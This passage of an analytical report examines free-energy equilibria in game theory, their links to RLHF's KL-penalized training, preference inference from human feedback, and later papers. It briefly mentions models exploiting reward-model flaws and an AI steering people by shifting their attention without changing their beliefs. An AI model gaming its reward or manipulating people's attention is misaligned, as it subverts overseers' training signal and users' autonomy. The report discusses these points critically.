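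A better solution is to measure the habit separately. Jacob, Wu and colleagues did this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), three years before the equilibrium paper. They trained a model to imitate human players of Diplomacy, a strategy board game, and used its policy as an "anchor". Their program then maximised expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the anchor, which is Hyland's one-shot objective with 1/β as the weight of the penalty. It predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and played much better. They used a closely related method in chess, where the imitation model alone predicted 53.2% of moves by players rated around 1900. Adding some search raised this to 54.3%, but giving the habit too little weight lowered it to 52.4%. This is decent evidence that habit and calculation together describe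 skilled players better than habit alone, although it comes from board games and the gain is small.

So the one-shot equilibrium is not new in substance. Hyland's contribution lies more in games with several steps, where theorists have to decide how to penalize departures from habit. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior-weighted equilibrium in which a player chooses a plan for every contingency and the penalty covers the whole plan. In Hyland's version, the penalty applies only in the situations that actually arise.

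Suppose a driver meets an ambulance on one trip in a thousand and habitually pulls over for it 10% of the time. Pulling over is worth 10 units of utility more than driving on. At β = 1, Hyland's driver pulls over for the ambulance more than 99.9% of the time. In the version with a complete plan, the expected benefit is only 0.01 when the plan is made, so the driver still pulls over about 10% of the time. Hyland's rule seems more natural for a person who thinks when the siren sounds, and the complete plan for an organisation that has to write its procedures beforehand. The more traditional version of quantal response for sequential games also treats each decision point separately, but its players ignore the effort their later choices will take, which Hyland's players take into account.

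The coarse correlated version and the separate world model for each player also go beyond McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 concept. The world models would be the larger advance, but the theorems don't yet use them.

### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Hyland proves that an equilibrium exists for one-shot games. The formula for π(a) continuously maps any set of policies to another set, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set maps to itself, and that set is an equilibrium. For sequential games, Hyland calls existence an open question, citing the "infinite-dimensional nature of the policy space" and the non-linear way partial observability links the players' choices.

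The first reason conflicts with the chapter's assumption of finitely many observations and steps, under which a policy is a finite list of probabilities. For example, a player who makes one of two observations at each of three steps has only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 observation histories to plan for. The non-linearity is real, but a change of variables appears to remove the difficulty. The argument for this comes from this report, not from Hyland, and is a sketch that a specialist should check.

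A *sequence-form plan* describes a player by the product of the player's own probabilities along each sequence of observations and actions, rather than by the probability of each action at each decision point. A driver who creeps forward with probability 0.5 and then, on seeing nothing, goes with probability 0.8 gives that sequence a weight of 0.4. The weights obey linear constraints, because the weights of the continuations after any observation must add up to the weight of the sequence before it. The possible plans therefore form a closed, bounded and convex set. With perfect recall, every plan corresponds to a policy.

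Now hold the other players' plans fixed. The probability of any history is the player's own weight for it, multiplied by factors that the player does not control, so expected utility is linear in the plan. The penalty for leaving the habit becomes a sum over decision points I:

Σ w(I) Σ x(I, a) log [x(I, a) / (x(I) π⁰(a | I))]

Here x(I) is the player's weight for reaching I, x(I, a) is the weight for reaching I and then taking action a, and w(I) is the probability that chance and the other players' moves allow the game to reach I. The function x log(x/y) is convex in x and y together, and w(I) is never negative, so the whole penalty is convex. The objective is also continuous in everyone's plans because the habit has full support, which keeps its logarithms finite.

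These are the conditions of a standard 1952 theorem, due to Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, which guarantees an equilibrium in independent strategies. If the argument is right, every game that meets Hyland's assumptions has an independent free-energy equilibrium, and therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Hou and colleagues make this more plausible by proving that an equilibrium exists at every level of rationality for finite sequential games with perfect recall and any number of players. They use sequence-form plans and a penalty for leaving a full-support reference policy. Their result doesn't directly settle Hyland's case, because their penalty lacks the factor w(I). Without that factor, each player has exactly one best response. In Hyland's version there may be several, because behaviour at a point the other players never let the game reach incurs no penalty. The 1952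 theorem allows for several best responses. Games without a final step would need a different argument.

### Finding an equilibrium

Hyland suggests that agents could look for an equilibrium by repeatedly choosing their best response to the others' current policies. This works in the prisoner's dilemma above but can fail at the crossing. Suppose there is no traffic light, both drivers have a uniform habit and β = 1, and each starts by going half the time. If they revise their policies simultaneously, both first switch to waiting about 99% of the time for fear of a collision. Each then finds the road almost clear and goes 87% of the time, so both go back to waiting. They end up alternating between hardly ever going and going 88% of the time. If they take turns to revise instead, they immediately reach an equilibrium in which one goes 88% of the time and the other almost always waits.

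Hyland warns that learning in games can cycle like this or even become chaotic, and that little is guaranteed for sequential games. Some special cases are easier. Jacob and colleagues prove that their algorithm for gradually adjusting policies with experience converges to an equilibrium in games with a single round. *What game are we playing?* (2018) shows that a penalty like Hou and colleagues' leads to a strictly convex problem in two-player sequential games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium of the game written as a choice between complete plans.

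Sequence-form plans help with larger games too. The number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the number of decision points, but the size of a sequence-form plan grows only in proportion to that number. Hou and colleagues use this to follow a path of equilibria from the reference policy towards perfect rationality. But the number of decision points can itself become very large. With ten possible observations at each of five steps, a player has 111,110 observation histories to plan for.

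Equilibria can still be hard to compute when agents are boundedly rational. Because of the cap on gains from deviating, an independent free-energy equilibrium at high β is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, and Hyland notes that finding even approximate versions of many traditional equilibria is intractable in general. The easy cases are those with low β, where each player's behaviour depends so little on the others' that repeated best responses in a one-shot game soon converge to something close to everyone's habits.

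## Cooperation, incentives and AI alignment

In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, Hyland and co-authors propose to study cooperation by comparing the equilibrium with joint free-energy minimisation, as if a planner chose everyone's policies for the group. The difference is how much the players lose by choosing separately. Game theorists call a similar comparison for ordinary utility the price of anarchy.

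### What players lose by choosing separately

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 can serve as an example. Let β = 1 for both players, and suppose for now that the group's free energy is the sum of theirs. If both cooperate with probability p and share a habit p⁰, each has a free energy of

G(p) = −(1 + 3p − p²) + p log(p / p⁰) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − p⁰)]

The bracket at the start is the expected payoff, and the rest is the effort of leaving the habit. In equilibrium, each player ignores the benefit that their cooperation brings the other. The planner counts it, and therefore chooses the p that satisfies

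p / (1 − p) = [p⁰ / (1 − p⁰)] exp(3 − 2p)

| Habit of cooperating | Outcome | Cooperation | Payoff | Effort | Free energy per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | equilibrium | 0.64 | 2.50 | 0.25 | −2.26 |
| 0.9 | group optimum | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.03 | −2.93 |
| 0.5 | equilibrium | 0.23 | 1.63 | 0.16 | −1.47 |
| 0.5 | group optimum | 0.80 | 2.76 | 0.19 | −2.57 |

For the habitual cooperators, the planner lowers free energy by 0.68 per player, and about a third of that comes from reduced effort. In equilibrium, these players work against a good habit to exploit each other. Players with a uniform habit gain more from the planner but have to make slightly more effort. Comparing payoffs alone would not show this difference.

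Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the workshop paper, and their simulated agents also sometimes missed the group optimum. The agents played two- and three-player games, and the payoffs sometimes changed during play. Each agent held separate beliefs about the internal state of every other agent and used them to plan. In games with several Nash equilibria, the researchers used the group's total expected free energy to study which conditions led the agents to each equilibrium.

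### Whose free energy counts most?

The 2024 abstract does not define the group's free energy, and chapter 10 of Hyland's thesis has no joint objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a plain sum over players and call this measure closely related to the one in the workshop paper. This makes a plain sum a natural reading of the group's free energy, but it causes problems when players differ in rationality.

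Rescaling one player's objective does not change the equilibria, but it does change the sum of the players' objectives. Each player's free energy contains their utility multiplied by β, so a planner who adds up the free energies gives a unit of utility four times as much weight for a player with β = 4 as for a player with β = 1.

Suppose these two players meet in the prisoner's dilemma, each with a habit of cooperating with probability 0.9. In equilibrium, the more rational player almost always defects and earns 4.05, while the less rational player cooperates 77% of the time and earns 0.26. The planner who minimises the plain sum makes the less rational player cooperate almost always and the more rational one only 6% of the time. The more rational player then earns 4.89 and the less rational one 0.17. The less rational player therefore has a lower payoff and expends more effort under the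 "group optimum" than without a planner.

Dividing each player's free energy by their β before adding avoids this. The planner then has both players cooperate at least 96% of the time, and they earn 2.89 and 3.07. But this requires knowing each player's β, which is hard to infer from their choices because a player who chooses decisively may be more rational or may have more at stake. Economists face the same difficulty whenever they compare one person's utility with another's. The authors hope to model human-AI interaction, where this difficulty matters because an AI system that optimises more reliably than its user would count for more in an undivided sum.

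### Preferences about other players

Players can also reach the group optimum without a planner if they care enough about each other. In the one-shot dilemma with equal β, the planner's solution is the equilibrium between players who value the other's payoff as much as their own. Partial concern also helps. With β = 1 and a habit of 0.9, players who value the other's payoff half as much as their own cooperate 87% of the time. If they value it more than two thirds as much, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

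Hyland allows for such motives by splitting the divergence between expected and preferred futures into the same terms as in the single-agent case, plus a *social preferences* term. This term measures the gap between what an agent expects others to observe and do and what it would like them to observe and do. Hyland connects it with empathy and dislike of inequality.

The name is too strong, because the term does not distinguish concern for others from a wish to use them. A selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma also prefers the other to cooperate. The term can even be positive for someone with no interest in others. Suppose you don't care which of two routes your neighbour takes, and you know the neighbour takes one of them nine times in ten. Your preference model gives the routes equal weight, so the term is 0.37. It would be zero if the neighbour chose by tossing a coin. Taken literally,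 the positive value means you would like your neighbour to be less predictable. The cross-entropy in the full objective cancels this effect, just as it cancels the extra curiosity, and real concern for others has to come from the utility function.

### Three ways to influence an agent

In a discussion without theorems, Hyland sketches how mechanism design might work for bounded agents and lists three things a designer can change.

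The designer can change an agent's world model by giving it information, but even true and encouraging information can reduce cooperation. If a player with a 0.9 habit expects the other to cooperate 64% of the time and then learns that the figure is 96%, its own cooperation falls from 64% to 56%, because defecting gains more against a cooperator.

Rewards and punishments change the preference model. In the example with equal β and a 0.9 habit, a fine of 3.04 for defecting moves the equilibrium to the group optimum, because a defection at that optimum lowers the other player's payoff by the same amount. Hyland warns that ingrained habits may require larger incentives than a designer expects. A fine of 2.1 is enough to make perfectly rational players always cooperate, but under the same fine, players with β = 1 who habitually cooperate one time in ten would cooperate only 21% of the time.

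Finally, the designer can change the environment and let agents discover the difference themselves. For example, a city might build a bridge over the foggy crossing and let drivers notice that they no longer need to stop.

This list omits habit, although the model treats it separately from beliefs and preferences. In the table above, raising the habit of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly triples cooperation with no change in payoffs. Hyland does suggest in the thesis's conclusion that "today's incentive can become tomorrow's habit" and eventually a social norm. It is an open question whether the behaviour would continue if the incentive were removed.

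Designers have limited foresight too. Hyland mentions governments that paid citizens for captured pests, which led people to start breeding them. The thesis also describes a subtler kind of influence, in which a persuader mentions only some features of an option. Hyland gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether any such shift of attention would make a given option rank first. An AI system could use this to steer people without changing their values or beliefs, and Hyland asks how anyone would distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation in that case.

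### What human feedback reveals

The clearest relevance to alignment lies in how developers learn what people want. Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of answers from a chatbot and picks the longer one 80% of the time. In the one-shot model, the logarithm of the odds is the sum of two parts:

log[π(long) / π(short)] = log[π⁰(long) / π⁰(short)] + β[u(long) − u(short)]

The left side is 1.39. If the reviewer has no habit either way, all of it reflects a preference for long answers. If the reviewer habitually picks the longer answer 80% of the time, there is no preference. If the habit is 90%, the preference part is −0.81, so the reviewer prefers the shorter answer but only sometimes overcomes the habit. The same data fit all three cases. Ortega made a similar point in the talk *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, where he said that such models lead to "an equivalence class of behaviourally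 indistinguishable decision problems".

A common method of learning from comparisons assumes that the odds depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. This is the formula above with a uniform habit. A developer who uses this method on this reviewer would train the chatbot to write longer answers in all three cases.

Varying the stakes can help here, as it would in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. Doubling the importance of each choice would raise the figure from 80% to 94% for the reviewer without a habit, leave it unchanged for the indifferent one, and lower it to 64% for the one who prefers short answers. This works only if habit and β stay the same when the stakes change. That is doubtful, because people may think harder about important choices. Even if they do stay the same, β is unknown, so the developer learns which answer a reviewer prefers but not how strongly,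 and cannot safely weigh one reviewer's preferences against another's.

A reviewer may also pick a wrong answer because it looks correct, and allowing for such false beliefs makes preferences harder to infer. The framework is useful here mainly because it makes explicit what a developer has to assume.

### Do language models fit?

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn high scores from a reward model while penalising its KL divergence from an earlier version. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

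π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / λ)

where y is a whole answer, r its reward and π_ref the earlier version. This is the formula for the one-shot agent, with π_ref as the habit and β = 1/λ. Hyland notes that researchers can view this training as approximate Bayesian inference, and expects that many artificial agents will fit the assumptions of the theory.

The mathematics fits well, but the penalty has a different meaning in AI training. For Hyland's agent it represents the effort of thinking, while developers use it to stop the model from drifting into odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty no longer applies when the finished model answers questions, so the model doesn't weigh it against reward.

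In one respect, language models suit the theory better than people do, because developers know both the habit and β. Suppose a question has two possible answers, training raised the probability of one from 0.1 to 0.5, and λ was 0.1. If training reached its optimum, the reward for that answer was 0.22 higher than for the other. This calculation recovers what the training rewarded on such questions, but it is little help in predicting what the model will pursue in unfamiliar situations. It also fails if developers add other kinds of training or drop the penalty.

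Two language models trained separately in this way would not generally be in a free-energy equilibrium either. To reach one, each would have to be trained against the other's current policy. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy program similarly searched for an equilibrium among players whose strategies were kept close to human play.

Another difference, Kulveit said in the 2024 AXRP interview, is that people see the results of their actions at once and learn from them. A language model's outputs also change the world, for example when people post them online, but the effects reach its training slowly, if at all. Models can now get quick feedback within a task by running code and reading the results, but this usually doesn't change their weights.

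### Agents made of agents

Kulveit thinks researchers would have a better chance of aligning AI if they had something like a "physics of intelligent systems" and relied less on rules of thumb. He wants this to include a theory of hierarchical agency, in which agents consist of other agents, as companies and countries do. Game theory describes competition between two companies well, but is less useful for describing how a company's aims relate to those of its employees. AI developers face this problem when a system has to serve an organisation whose members disagree, or when many AI systems working together pursue a goal that none of them would pursue alone.

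Under joint free-energy minimisation, if everyone has the same β and the planner may coordinate their moves, a group in a one-shot game behaves like a single bounded agent whose utility is the sum of its members' utilities. But this result assumes the coordination, and a theory of hierarchical agency would have to explain when separate players come to act this way. Hyland's thesis leaves that question open, but suggests looking for conditions under which shared predictions and preferences emerge from interactions between the members.

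*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), an earlier study, uses a free-energy approach to explain part of the structure such groups might have. The organisations it models deal optimally with their members' limits. Specialists perform better because they face fewer tasks, but they need others to coordinate them, which produces a hierarchy. This explains why a hierarchy can be efficient, but not whether self-interested members would form one.

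### Work since 2024

Few researchers have built on the equilibrium itself. In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, including Hyland, treat social power largely as control over other people's attention. They suggest free-energy equilibria as a starting point for analysing such power, and warn that a society may settle into an equilibrium in which a few agents control the rest. They discuss this in one paragraph and don't calculate an equilibrium.

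*Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (Nakamura, 2026) cites the workshop paper as related work but develops a different model. In simulations, its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, except that they can cooperate to any degree. A network with a memory of past rounds supplies the agent's habitual action, and a KL divergence measures how far the network's internal state has moved from its usual pattern. The agent normally gives habit a weight of 0.85, but when the opponent defects, the weight falls to 0.05 and the agent retaliates within five rounds. This agent earned more than one that always copied the opponent's last move. The design addresses a weakness of the one-shot model, in which habitual cooperators are easy to exploit.

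The closest resemblance is in two papers from a French and Algerian group. In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) do not cite the 2024 paper. They assign a free energy to every coalition (a subset of players who coordinate) and make coalitions with lower free energy more likely. They argue that the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their follow-up, *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), gives an explicit limit on how much any player can gain by deviating, which is N log 2/β for N players.

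The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. At β = 10, the claimed limit on what one player can gain by deviating is 0.14. The coalition of both players has the highest total payoff, 6, so it forms almost every time and both players cooperate, yet either could still gain about 2 by defecting. The proof limits how much the group's total can change and then wrongly treats this as a limit on one player's gain. The 2024 authors wanted to contrast these two quantities.

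Both papers also predict that an agent's influence on its group first rises and then falls as its observations become more precise. The first paper reports this pattern for neurons, fish and learning agents, but all three simulations use the same formula, which includes a penalty for high precision. Without the penalty, influence would only rise. For the fish and the learning agents, the researchers chose the penalty's size to produce the peaks they report. For the neurons, the formula puts the peak near 3.2, but the researchers report 0.71.

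The second paper uses drone recordings of traffic at two Swiss roundabouts. The researchers added noise to vehicles' positions and measured how much each vehicle contributed to predictions of where traffic would go next. They report that this contribution peaked at a precision of about 4.1. But in a later comparison, an algorithm that adjusted the precision did no better than fixed values of 2 and 5. The vehicles had human drivers, but the experiment tests a forecasting method and does not explain the drivers' strategic choices.

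None of this later work compares the predictions of free-energy equilibrium with choices made by people or deployed AI systems. The nearest evidence is still Jacob and colleagues' work on Diplomacy and chess, which predates the concept.
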